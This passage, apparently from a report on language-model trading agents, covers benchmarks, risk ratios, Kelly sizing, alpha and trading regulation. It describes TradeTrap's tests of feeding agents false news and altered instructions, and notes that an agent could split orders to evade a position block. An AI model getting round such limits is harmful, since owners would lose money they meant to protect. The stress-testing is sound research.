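The laboratory was studying its own product and hasn't released the raw records of the second fleet. But it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fleet's losses, and it has retracted three of its earlier results. Its conclusion that the software around a model matters more than the model itself calls for more caution, because the laboratory builds that software. The gain from automatic orders supports the conclusion, but other researchers should test it on other agents.

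### When an agent has the wrong information

Agents can also build up dangerous positions because their information is wrong. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, tested this by deliberately introducing one fault at a time into a simulation of a single October. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 large US technology and other Nasdaq stocks, with no fees or slippage. One type of agent chose its own steps and tools, and the other followed a fixed sequence. Yan and colleagues recorded the largest share of the account that each agent put into one stock:

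| Agent and condition | Return | Maximum drawdown | Largest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, no fault | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Flexible, with real news added | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Flexible, with false news | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Flexible, with altered instructions | 0.9% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Flexible, with wrong record of holdings | 9.8% | 3.1% | 63% |
| Fixed sequence, no fault | 0.9% | 1.6% | 19% |
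| Fixed sequence, with wrong record of holdings | −61.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

The flexible agent earned more with a wrong record of its holdings than with a correct one. The wrong record always showed that it held none of one stock, so it kept buying more, and the stock rose that month. An owner who looked only at the return would have seen an improvement, even though the agent had accidentally put most of its account into that stock.

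The agent with the fixed sequence lost 61 percent of its account through the opposite mistake. Its record always showed shares to sell, so it kept selling and built up a large short position in a rising market. Its positions averaged about 6.5 times the value of the account. Yan and colleagues still report a Sharpe ratio of 1.98 for this agent. This can happen when returns are so volatile that a few huge percentage gains on the little money left pull up the average.

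Even accurate news led the flexible agent to concentrate its holdings. Its largest position rose from 39 to 80 percent and its drawdown doubled, although it also earned more. With altered instructions, the same agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had almost everything in one stock. The agent with the fixed sequence kept its largest position below 20 percent when it received false news or altered instructions. The fixed sequence seems to have protected it from both, but not from a false record of what it owned.

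One month is too short to draw strong conclusions from the differences in return. The agent with the fixed sequence earned 5.8 percent with false news and about 0.9 percent without it, and false news is unlikely to have improved its trades. The 61 percent loss also depends on the simulation keeping open a short position that a real broker would probably have closed much earlier.

The growth of the positions is stronger evidence because it follows directly from the faults. An ordinary software error, such as a record that fails to update after a trade, could have the same effect without deliberate interference. In both cases where the record of holdings was wrong, the simulated exchange still had the correct figures, so software that compared the two records before each order could have stopped the agent after its first mistaken trade.

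## Weighing return against risk

The *TradeTrap* agent that lost 61 percent of its account had a Sharpe ratio of 1.98, about twice the S&P 500's in the 1990s. Ratios that combine return and risk are popular because they reduce a whole record to one number for ranking any set of agents. But each ratio measures only one kind of risk, so an agent can improve its score by taking another kind.

### Four ratios

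The Sharpe ratio has three common alternatives:

Sortino ratio = (r̄ − target) / √[ Σ min(rₜ − target, 0)² / n ]

Calmar ratio = annual return / maximum drawdown

information ratio = average return above a benchmark / standard deviation of that difference

The Sharpe ratio rewards steady returns, and it counts an unusually large gain as risk. Suppose an agent earns 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 and 3 percent over six months. Its monthly Sharpe ratio is 1.8. If the last month's gain had been 30 percent, the ratio would have been 0.6, even though no month would have been worse.

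In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the next year. The analyst buys those and shorts the rest. On US data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy never had a losing year and typically earned about 64 percent a year in a single industry. When spread equally over all the industries, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26.

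The ratio is also misleading when returns are negative. If two agents each trail the risk-free rate by 10 percent, one with 10 percent volatility and the other with 40, their ratios are −1 and −0.25, so the more volatile agent ranks higher. Gambera's *On Simple Indicators of Investment Performance* discusses the ratio's odd behaviour after long market falls. Most agents in the live contests lost money, so this is a practical problem for their rankings.

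The Sortino ratio counts only returns below a target, often zero, as risk, so it doesn't penalize large gains. Plantinga and de Groot, in *Risk-Adjusted Performance Measures and Implied Risk Attitudes*, found that its rankings suit fairly cautious investors, while Sharpe rankings suit investors who mind risk less. The Sortino ratio's weakness is that it depends on the losses in the record, which may be very few. An agent whose returns have never fallen below the target has an infinite ratio.

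The Calmar ratio comes closest to measuring what an owner worries about, but it depends on the single largest fall and favours short records. A builder can raise an agent's ratio by restarting its record after a bad month.

An agent earns a high information ratio by beating its benchmark consistently. The ratio does not account for the benchmark's own risk, and leverage alone can raise it. An agent that borrows to hold 1.2 times the index beats the index by 0.2 times the index's return above the risk-free rate, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.2 times the index's volatility. Its information ratio therefore equals the index's Sharpe ratio, even though the agent has shown no skill. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, uses a version with alpha (the return left after removing market exposure) in the numerator, so holding a leveraged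 index no longer raises the ratio.

Here are the results for agents A and B after costs, assuming a risk-free rate of zero. The last column shows B's results with its one large loss replaced by an ordinary gain.

| | Agent A | Agent B | B without the large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net return | 6% | 6% | 26% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.95 | 0.29 | 4.0 |
| Sortino ratio | 1.4 | 0.32 | 7.1 |
| Calmar ratio | about 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.41 | at least 4.1 |

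A scores better than B on all three ratios in the year as it happened. There is about a 36 percent chance that B's large loss doesn't occur in a given year, and B would then score much better than A on all three. Using several ratios therefore gives little protection against a risk that is missing from the record.

### Raising a ratio without skill

Goetzmann and colleagues also worked out the highest Sharpe ratio that an investor with no skill can reach. Let pᵢ be the probability of market outcome i, and let qᵢ be today's price of a contract that pays $1 if it happens. Ignoring interest,

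maximum Sharpe ratio = √( Σ qᵢ² / pᵢ − 1 )

The portfolio with the maximum Sharpe ratio loses most in the outcomes whose contracts cost the most relative to their probability. Those are usually crashes, because investors pay extra for protection against them. Suppose a crash has a 2 percent chance each month and $1 of protection costs 4 cents. The maximum Sharpe ratio is then 0.14 a month, or about 0.5 a year, and an agent can reach it by selling the protection. In the roughly 78 percent of years without a crash, the agent earns the same 4 cents every month, so its volatility is zero and its measured Sharpe ratio is infinite.

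With ordinary options, the best version sells both puts and calls (which give the buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price). It gives up the largest gains, collects a regular income and remains heavily exposed to crashes. Integral, a Dallas hedge fund, seems to have done something similar. In 1998 it claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry, and its manager promised returns of 1 to 2 percent a month unless stocks fell more than 30 percent. The Art Institute of Chicago lost almost $43 million in the fund.

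Some ways of inflating the Sharpe ratio don't require options. Rácz describes managers who make a lucky gain early in the year and then move everything into risk-free investments. An agent that makes a profit on one day and holds cash for the rest of the year has an annual Sharpe ratio of exactly 1.0, whatever the size of the profit, and a single bet on a coin toss could produce that result half the time. Managers can also spread a loss over several months of reports, which lowers the volatility without changing the average return. This is hard to do with assets that trade constantly, but an agent that values rarely traded tokens at old prices may get the same effect by accident.

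### The winner depends on the ratio

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten language models on the 300 large Chinese stocks of the CSI 300 index, from January 2024 to April 2026. Their benchmark is called KTD-Fin. These are the four models with the highest returns, with Calmar ratios calculated from the published returns and drawdowns:

| Model | Total return | Sharpe | Calmar | Information ratio | Rank by stock selection |
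|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | **85.3%** | 1.13 | 1.34 | **0.48** | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | **1.15** | **1.57** | 0.29 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.26 | **1** |

Three different models rank first, depending on the measure. Doubao's lead in the Sharpe ratio is far too small to be meaningful, but its lead in the Calmar ratio reflects a real difference in this record, a maximum drawdown of 15.6 percent against Qwen's 24.5 percent. An owner who shuts down any agent after a 20 percent fall would have kept Doubao but shut down Qwen, and so missed Qwen's higher return.

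### A score that is harder to manipulate

Goetzmann, Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that such tricks can work even when trading costs are high, and proposed a measure to replace the ratios:

score = 1 / [(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{ (1/T) Σ [(1 + rₜ) / (1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ) }

Here T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each period in years, and ρ, usually 2 or 3, describes how much the investor dislikes risk. The score is the guaranteed yearly return above the risk-free rate that such an investor would like as much as the agent's actual record.

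With ρ = 3, each period enters the average as 1/(1 + r)², so a 50 percent loss counts as 4 and a 50 percent gain as 0.44. This makes the score react strongly to large losses. The score also treats each period separately, which removes the benefit of moving to cash after a lucky start. If ρ suits the benchmark, an investor without special information can't expect to score higher by departing from that benchmark.

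When returns follow a bell curve, Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, shows that the formula reduces to

score ≈ average return above the risk-free rate − ρσ²/2

Agent A scores 5.4 percent with ρ = 3. If B's results are expressed as percentages of a $10,000 account, B scores −1.5 percent, so this investor would rather hold cash. The bell-curve version would have given B about zero, and B's lopsided losses account for the 1.5-point difference. With ρ = 2, B scores +1.3 percent. Whether an agent looks worth funding can therefore depend on ρ, so a report should state the value used.

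The extra deduction for rare large losses is often small. In Maillard's base case, with monthly volatility of 6 percent, one unit of negative skewness raises the total deduction for risk by only about 3 percent. The score also deducts nothing for a loss that hasn't happened. In the year without its large loss, B would score 25 percent.

A related check, the doubt ratio, measures how much an investor would have to dislike risk for the score to fall to zero. Rácz reports that Brown et al. (2010) found doubt ratios above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and that other statistical tests had already flagged about 80 percent of those 34. B's lucky year would have a doubt ratio of about 126, high enough to make an owner look more closely at B's trades.

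### Leverage, compound growth and the Kelly fraction

An agent that doubles all its positions with borrowed money doubles both its return above the risk-free rate and its volatility. Its Sharpe ratio stays the same, but its chance of ruin rises because losses compound.

An account that gains 20 percent and then loses 20 percent has an average return of zero and ends 4 percent lower. The loss follows from the approximation ln(1 + r) ≈ r − r²/2. Averaged over many periods with small returns, it gives

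compound growth ≈ average return − σ²/2

In the example, σ is 20 percent, so the account shrinks by about 2 percent per period, or 4 percent over two. If B scaled its positions with its account, the same effect would reduce the return from its twenty trades from 6 percent to 3.9 percent.

With leverage L, the average return grows in proportion to L but the deduction grows with L². Take an asset with an average return of 8 percent, a volatility of 20 percent and, for simplicity, no interest on borrowed money:

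| Leverage | Average return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Compound growth | Chance of ever losing half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 20% | 0.4 | 6% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 16% | 40% | 0.4 | 8% | 50% |
| 4 | 32% | 80% | 0.4 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 40% | 100% | 0.4 | −10% | 100% |

The last column assumes that prices follow a random walk without jumps, and that the agent keeps its leverage constant and trades forever. At leverage of 5, which is the median in the Hyperliquid fleet, the average account grows by 40 percent a year while the typical account shrinks by about 10 percent, because a few very large winners pull up the average. Liquidation would make these results worse.

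Growth is highest at

L* = (average return − risk-free rate) / σ²

which is 2 in this example. This is the Kelly fraction, the share of an account that maximizes its long-run growth. A value above 1 means borrowing. For a single bet that pays b dollars per dollar staked and wins with probability p, the Kelly fraction is

f* = [bp − (1 − p)] / b

An agent with a 55 percent chance of winning an even bet should stake 10 percent of its account. If it stakes 20 percent, its long-run growth is about zero.

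Full Kelly betting is uncomfortable even when the bettor has estimated the odds correctly. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024) gives the example of a coin bet that wins 75 percent of the time, where the Kelly stake is half the account on each bet. Three losses in a row leave one eighth of the money. The bettor can never lose everything, but may not have the patience or budget to recover.

The bigger danger is overestimating the edge. If the agent's true chance of winning is 52 percent instead of 55, a stake of 10 percent slowly shrinks the account, while a stake of 5 percent still grows it. Many professionals therefore bet a fraction of the Kelly amount. Betting half the Kelly amount keeps about three quarters of the growth, as the first two rows of the table show, and cuts the chance of ever losing half the account from 50 to 12.5 percent.

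B's record implies a Kelly fraction of about 1.2 times its account, so B appears to be slightly below the limit. But the record is too short to rule out one large loss every 15 trades, the rate at which B would only break even. At that rate, the Kelly fraction is roughly zero and B shouldn't trade at all.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can manage bets over a long period. The models bet on a simulated replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season and could build their own statistical models from historical data. A model could grow its account only if its probabilities were more accurate than those implied by the bookmakers' odds. Each model was run five times, and all of them lost money on average. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 8 percent. Only 3 of 25 runs made a profit, and several models went broke.

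The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3 percent made winning difficult, but the models could have avoided large losses by betting pennies, which met the requirement to bet on every match day. The Kelly stake for a bettor without an edge is zero, so the losses suggest that the models acted on edges they didn't have. Grady and colleagues also found them poor at allowing for errors in their own estimates.

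### Beta, alpha and the passive alternative

Even a good ratio can come from holding assets that went up. Beta measures how strongly an agent's return moves with the market, and alpha is what remains. The simplest version fits a line through the daily returns:

rₜ − r_f = α + β(mₜ − r_f) + εₜ

Here mₜ is the market's return and εₜ is the part of the day's return that the line doesn't explain. An agent with a beta of 0.5 should be compared with a passive portfolio that holds half its money in an index fund and half in government bills. Suppose the market returns 12 percent, bills return 4 percent and the agent returns 6 percent. The passive portfolio would have earned 8 percent, so the agent's alpha is −2 percent. Comparing the agent with the full index would understate its performance in a rising market and overstate it in a falling one.

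Besides being exposed to the market, an agent may favour small companies, fast-growing ones or recent winners. An owner can buy most of these styles cheaply through funds, so analysts add a factor for each style to the regression. If they leave one out, its return can be counted as alpha.

Rácz notes that alpha doesn't show how much extra risk the manager took to earn it. An agent with positive alpha can double it by doubling its positions. Selling options can also create apparent alpha.

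### rta-bench-1

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports the most thorough test of alpha in language-model agents. Wang ran the benchmark, rta-bench-1, on three periods of the US stock market: the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of 56 large stocks, without borrowing or short selling. It made a decision after every fifth trading day, and its orders filled at the next morning's opening price. The simulation charged 5 basis points per trade, part of the overnight price change, and a market-impact cost. Idle cash earned interest.

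The benchmark shows each headline only after the minute it was published. Wang shows why with a simple rule that buys after good company news and shorts after bad. The rule earned 32.0 bp per trade in 2026 when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date. It lost 6.7 bp with the correct publication times and trading from the next open, because many of the headlines came out after the market had closed.

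Six models from four companies completed 91 runs. About half of the runs hid company names and dates, since the models might remember what happened. These are the average results of the hidden-name runs, with alpha as a yearly rate after removing exposure to the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum (recent winners):

| | 2026 return | 2026 alpha | 2022 return | 2022 alpha | 2020 return | 2020 alpha |
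|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | 3.5% | −3.7% | −3.0% | 0.9% | −8.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −1.6% | −8.4% | −8.9% | 13.7% | −9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −1.2% | −5.3% | −1.0% | 16.9% | −2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 1.8% | 0.4% | −0.5% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | −3.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% | −2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −8.7% | −1.6% | 2.7% | 10.6% | 7.7% |
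| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | – | −5.9% | – | 67.4% | – |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | – | −18.6% | – | 17.2% | – |

All six models did much better than the index in 2022, mostly because they held a lot of cash and had an average of only 44 percent of their money in stocks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result shows why the market factor alone isn't enough to explain returns. Its market beta of 0.55 implied a loss of about 10 percent that year, but it ended with a small gain. Its alpha was still −0.5 percent, so its style exposures account for the difference. Most agents had avoided growth stocks, which fell hardest.

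No run had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because one year of returns gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an alpha would have had to reach roughly 14 percent to be significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1 percent, so any skill at picking stocks was probably small on average.

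In the median run, exposure to the market and styles accounted for 78 percent of the return. Wang calculates this share from the absolute sizes of the return's parts, so gains and losses don't cancel out. The other 22 percent was not necessarily profit from skill, because alpha was often negative.

The individual trades lead to the same conclusion. Wang compared each one with the same trade in a random stock from the same industry on the same day. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. The stocks they sold beat the index by 0.32 percent over the next five trading days. The agents preferred stocks with good news, but in a separate test, two models earned about as much with no headlines, or with headlines about the wrong company, as they did with the correct headlines.

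The agents timed the market worst in 2020. They had 69 percent of their money in stocks when the market peaked on February 19 and 14 percent when it reached its low on March 23. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42 percent. A fixed rule that followed price trends made almost three times as much as the best model did on average, although the choice of stocks helped the rule. All 56 stocks are among today's largest companies, and holding them in equal amounts would have earned 40.1 percent in 2020.

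When two runs of the same model over the same period differed only in their random seed, they ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The seed only sets the false names given to the stocks, and repeating a run with the same seed produced a similar difference of 5.4 points. In 2026 the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart, so one run of each isn't enough to rank most of them.

#### Rules about cash, shorting and borrowing

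The agents were much better at following rules than at choosing stocks. In a side study with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30 percent in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky. Across six pairs of runs, the rule lowered the share in stocks by 30.3 points and the maximum drawdown by 9.4 points on average. It had no measurable effect on the return, with an estimate of −5.6 points and an interval from −19.4 to 4.5.

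The rule mainly works like lower leverage. A permanent cash reserve of 30 percent cut the drawdown more than the rule did, by 12.7 points. The reserve raised the return by 11.9 points in 2022 but lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020, when the agent missed part of the rebound. An owner can reduce the drawdown this way, but is likely to give up return in some markets.

Changing the account's rules had similar effects. Three models traded the nine assets in 54 runs, some allowing short selling and some allowing positions worth up to twice the account. Short selling raised the return by 9.0 points in 2022 but lowered it by 14.4 points in 2020, because the agents went short after the crash. No model borrowed, even though the prompt explained that it could. The crypto agents behaved very differently, but they often had instructions from their owners and prompts to use leverage, which suggests that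 instructions matter more than any tendency of the models to take risks. Alpha stayed negative in all but one setting.

### The same split on Chinese stocks

KTD-Fin used larger models and let them trade every day, with prices and trading volumes but no news. Zhu and colleagues hid company names and dates, and ten models that tried to identify both from the hidden data succeeded at most 1.5 percent of the time. For each day, they estimated how much of every stock's return came from a common market movement and from nine styles such as momentum and volatility. They then applied these estimates to each agent's holdings. The remainder is stock selection:

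| Model | Total | Selection | Style | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 0.2% | 16.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3% | −0.7% | 29.2% | 41.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 53.3% | −4.7% | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.6% | −7.4% | 26.4% | 29.6% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 33.3% | −13.7% | 17.5% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9% | −14.9% | 11.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | −38.5% | 23.6% | 38.3% |
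| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.6% | −43.0% | 23.1% | 38.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.1% | −61.9% | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7% | −77.8% | 22.0% | 32.1% |

These figures are averages over several runs and the returns in the earlier table are medians, which is one reason the totals differ.

Every agent earned a good return from the market and investment styles, but only Claude Opus 4.7 did not lose money on stock selection. Qwen's lead came largely from style. GPT-5.5 ranked second by return in the earlier table, but its stock selection reduced its return by almost 15 percentage points. Its return was still well above the index's 36.9 percent, so an owner who saw only that return would have had no reason to suspect poor stock selection.

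The four agents with the worst selection also traded by far the most. Their yearly turnover, counting purchases and sales, was between 73 and 101, compared with 14 to 44 for the others. The selection formula doesn't deduct trading costs, so fees can't explain these losses, which seem to come from poor picks.

The agents also tended to pick volatile stocks that had recently moved a lot. Eighteen conventional machine-learning models, trained on earlier Chinese data, mostly picked less volatile stocks with steady upward trends. The best of them earned 86.6 percent, about the same as Qwen, with a maximum drawdown of only 7.4 percent. Fourteen of the eighteen beat the index, compared with five of the ten language models. The conventional models had an advantage because they were trained for this specific task, but an owner could use them instead of a language model.

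### The case for better data and faster trading

Neither benchmark rules out better agents. Wang tested small and mid-size models that traded some of the world's most closely watched stocks once a week, using public news but no tools or long-term memory. Three of the six models had only one run per period in each format. KTD-Fin addresses some of these limits, because its larger models traded daily and could use research tools, but they also traded large companies and had no news or accounting data. News takes longer to affect the share prices of small companies, so an agent that reads quickly may have more of an advantage there.

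Faster execution might also help. After earnings news or a change in a company's forecast in 2026, ten of the most heavily covered stocks moved an average of 0.40 percent relative to the index, in the direction of the news, within about an hour. The gain left for an agent trading after that hour could not be distinguished from zero. To capture the first move, an agent would need a live news feed and permission to trade outside normal hours, when companies publish most of these announcements. Wang also looked for a profit from trading within minutes and found none, but the minute-by-minute data covered only one earnings season.

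Wang recommends that builders supply their own advantage, such as private data or a tested signal, and use the language model to carry out the plan. The suggestion is reasonable, but neither benchmark tested such an agent. If one does well, its owner will need the same comparison with a passive portfolio to tell whether the data or signal added anything.

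## What limits on trading change

An owner who can't improve an agent's choice of trades can still restrict how it trades. Wang's cash rule, for example, reduced the agent's drawdown with no measurable effect on its return. Owners, brokers and regulators can also set transaction limits, which cap how often, how much or how fast an agent may trade.

### Types of limit

Some common limits would affect agents A and B very differently:

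| Limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 250 round trips a year | Loses three quarters of its trades | No effect |
| One new position per trading day | Loses about three quarters of its trades | No effect |
| Yearly turnover of 100 | Loses half its trades | No effect |
| Purchases of $50,000 a month | Loses about 70 percent of its trades | No effect in a typical month |
| Orders of at most $5,000 | No effect | Needs two orders to open each position |
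| Positions of at most $5,000 | No effect | Halves every gain and loss |

Caps on the number, pace and total value of trades do not affect B, even though B is the agent that can lose $1,800 on one trade. A position cap of $5,000 would reduce that loss to $900 and B's maximum drawdown in the worst order of trades from 24.4 to 12.2 percent. It would also reduce B's yearly profit from $600 to $300, leaving its Sharpe ratio unchanged.

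A spending limit can cap either the money an agent can use at one time or the total value of its purchases. An owner who puts $10,000 into a separate agent account, as Robinhood's customers do, sets the first kind of limit. A could still buy $2 million of assets over the year, because each sale frees money for the next purchase. The owner would have to cap the total value of A's purchases to limit the fees it pays, and cap the size of B's positions to limit what it can lose on one trade.

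Permissions also limit what an agent can do. In DX Terminal Pro, the agent's side of the system could swap tokens but could not withdraw money or change the owner's settings, according to Barton and colleagues. Owners could set the maximum slippage anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent and the maximum trade size from 5 percent to 100 percent, which is the same as having no cap on trade size.

### What the law limits

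US rules used to require brokers to count day trades, in which a customer buys and sells the same security on one day. Customers who made many of them had to keep at least $25,000 in their margin account, an account that allows borrowing. FINRA (2026), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, abolished both the count and the minimum from June 4, 2026. Brokers have until October 20, 2027 to make the change, so an agent's owner still needs to check which rules a broker applies. Charles Schwab said in *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum* that it planned to stop counting day trades on June 8, 2026.

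If Agent A opened and closed its four positions a day in a US margin account, the old rules would have required more than its $10,000. The new rules allow all 1,000 trades.

Under the new rules, brokers must compare the money in the account with the margin it needs. They must do this for each day the customer makes a trade that uses up margin, such as buying a stock or selling one short. They may monitor accounts continuously and block trades that would cause a shortfall, or make a single calculation for the day. A broker that calculates only once may discover a shortfall after the agent has traded.

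Customers must cover a shortfall as promptly as possible. If a customer makes a practice of paying late and leaves a shortfall uncovered for five business days, the broker must stop that customer from borrowing more or adding to short positions. The freeze lasts 90 days or until the customer covers the shortfall. Small shortfalls (up to $500 for a $10,000 account) don't count towards a practice of paying late.

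Brokers also have to check orders before they reach an exchange. Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker with direct access to a US exchange must reject orders that would take a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, and it chooses the thresholds. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists weaknesses at some firms, including unreasonable daily limits and price checks that skip certain order types.

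In June 2026 the SEC, the US securities regulator, proposed amending the market access rule as part of a wider rollback. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the amendments as conforming changes to provisions that refer to another rule, Rule 611. The market access rule mentions it only in an exemption for brokers that route orders for exchanges, so the proposal appears to leave the limits on customers' orders in place.

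The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's (2016) regulation on algorithmic trading requires investment firms, before they deploy an algorithm, to limit the number of assets it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of markets it uses. Firms must also block orders with extreme prices or sizes and cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. After a strategy has been executed a number of times that the firm sets in advance, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry* dates the current version of these order limits to January 2018.

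The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, distinguishes between hard and soft blocks. A soft block warns a trader, who can override it. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory, and traders must not be able to get around them by changing the settings or splitting a large order into smaller ones. An agent could also split orders. If code refuses B's $10,000 order but accepts two $5,000 orders, B ends up with the same position.

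ESMA also notes that the rules for algorithmic trading still apply when a person approves each order, if a computer has determined the price, size or timing. The rules don't cover a program that only suggests a trade, as long as a person decides the details and no algorithm executes the order. They don't specifically mention AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI trading as high-risk.

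These laws apply to brokers and investment firms and are mainly meant to protect those firms and the markets. An agent can lose its owner's whole deposit without breaking any of them, so owners need their own limits.

### When it is better not to trade

In economic theory, trading costs are a reason to skip some trades even when the agent's forecasts are good. Suppose an agent wants to hold half its account in a stock fund and half in cash. The fund's price moves every day, so the split is almost never exactly even. Restoring the even split every day would mean paying trading costs to correct differences that hardly matter.

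A better policy is to do nothing while the share of the portfolio in stocks stays inside a band around the target. When the share reaches the edge of the band, the investor trades just enough to keep it from going further, rather than returning it to the target. George Constantinides described this policy in 1986, and Mark Davis and Andrew Norman proved in 1990 that it is optimal for an investor with one risky asset and costs proportional to the value traded.

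The width of the band balances two losses. If w is the distance from the target to either edge, the harm from holding the wrong amount of stock grows with w². The cost of trading is proportional to 1/w, because prices take longer to cross a wider band. For small costs, the sum of the two losses is lowest at about

w = [3c × s² × (1 − s)² / (2ρ)]^(1/3)

Here c is the cost per side, s is the target share and ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. With a target of 50 percent, a cost of 5 bp and ρ = 3, w is 2.5 percentage points, so the agent should not trade while stocks make up between 47.5 and 52.5 percent of its portfolio. At a cost of 40 bp, w doubles to 5 points. Because w grows with the cube root of the cost, even very low costs justify a fairly wide band.

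A flat fee per order changes the second part of the policy. The fee is the same whatever the order's size, so the agent should trade further towards the target each time it trades.

Nicolae Gârleanu and Lasse Pedersen studied a different kind of cost in 2013. In their model, larger orders cost more per dollar, as they do when an order moves the price. The best policy is then to move only part of the way in each period:

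new position = old position + τ × (aim − old position)

The fraction τ is smaller when trading is more expensive. If an agent holds $2,000 of a stock, aims for $10,000 and has a τ of 25 percent, it buys $2,000 on the first day, $1,500 on the second and $1,125 on the third. The aim depends on where the target is likely to be later, so a signal that will fade by tomorrow has less influence than one that will last for months.

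A no-trade band blocks small corrections and allows large ones. A cap on the number of trades counts small and large corrections the same, so an agent can use up its allowance on trades that barely matter.

### When more trades help

Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management", from 1989, is the main argument against trading less:

information ratio ≈ skill × √(number of independent bets per year)

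Skill here means the correlation between an investor's forecasts and what happens. An investor with a correlation of 0.05 who makes 100 independent bets a year has an information ratio of about 0.5. With 400 equally good bets, the ratio is about 1.0. Average profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation of profit grows only with the square root of that number, because some of the good and bad luck cancels out.

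The same reasoning applies to Agent A's Sharpe ratio. A earns an average of $0.60 per trade after costs, with a standard deviation of $20, which gives a ratio of 0.03 for a single trade. Multiplying by √1,000 gives 0.95 for the year.

This calculation depends heavily on the trades being independent. If every pair of A's trades had a correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 trades would be equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and A's Sharpe ratio would be 0.29.

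Grinold's formula also leaves out costs, and additional trades help only if they earn more than they cost. Before costs, A's average profit is $2.60 per trade and its Sharpe ratio is 4.1.

### Agent A with a cap

Suppose A's owner limits it to 250 round trips a year. If A can't predict which trades will do best, the 250 it keeps are as good as the 750 it gives up. Its gross profit falls to $650, its costs to $500 and its net profit to $150.

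To earn $600 again, A has to increase its positions from $2,000 to $8,000. The standard deviation of each trade then rises from $20 to $80, and the standard deviation of the yearly result doubles from $632 to $1,265. A's Sharpe ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.47. If its yearly results follow a bell curve, the chance of a losing year rises from 17 to 32 percent.

Like the fewer, larger positions that Nof1 encouraged, this change doesn't reduce fees. A now opens 250 positions of $8,000 each, which total the same $2 million as before, so it still pays $2,000 in costs. Because it makes a quarter as many trades and holds each for the same length of time, it holds an average of one large position instead of four small ones.

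A cap can raise A's profit if A can identify its better trades. Suppose half of its trades earn an average of $4.20 before costs and the other half earn $1.00. The average is still $2.60, but after the $2 cost, trades in the better half earn $2.20 each and trades in the worse half lose $1.00 each. If A makes only the better half under a cap of 500 trades, its profit rises from $600 to $1,100.

| Yearly cap | Profit if A drops trades at random | Sharpe ratio | Profit if A drops its worst trades first | Sharpe ratio |
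|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $600 | 0.95 | $600 | 0.95 |
| 500 | $300 | 0.67 | $1,100 | 2.46 |
| 250 | $150 | 0.47 | $550 | 1.74 |

The table keeps positions at $2,000 and assumes a standard deviation of $20 for all trades. Even an agent that chooses well earns less under a cap of 250 trades, because it has to give up some profitable ones. Letting A trade only when it expects to earn more than $2 would work better than any fixed cap, provided its expectations are accurate. There is reason to doubt that they would be, because the models' confidence scores in Alpha Arena had no apparent connection to how well they traded.

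The period a cap covers also matters. At about four trades a day, A would use up a yearly allowance of 250 by around the end of March and then stop trading until January. A limit of one new position a day allows almost the same total but spreads it over the year.

### When a cap blocks an exit

A cap that counts every order can stop an agent from limiting a loss. Suppose Agent B may send only two orders a day. One morning it closes an old position and opens a new one worth $10,000. At noon the new position is down 2 percent, or $200, and B tries to sell, but the cap blocks the order. By the next morning it is down 18 percent, and B sells at a loss of $1,800.

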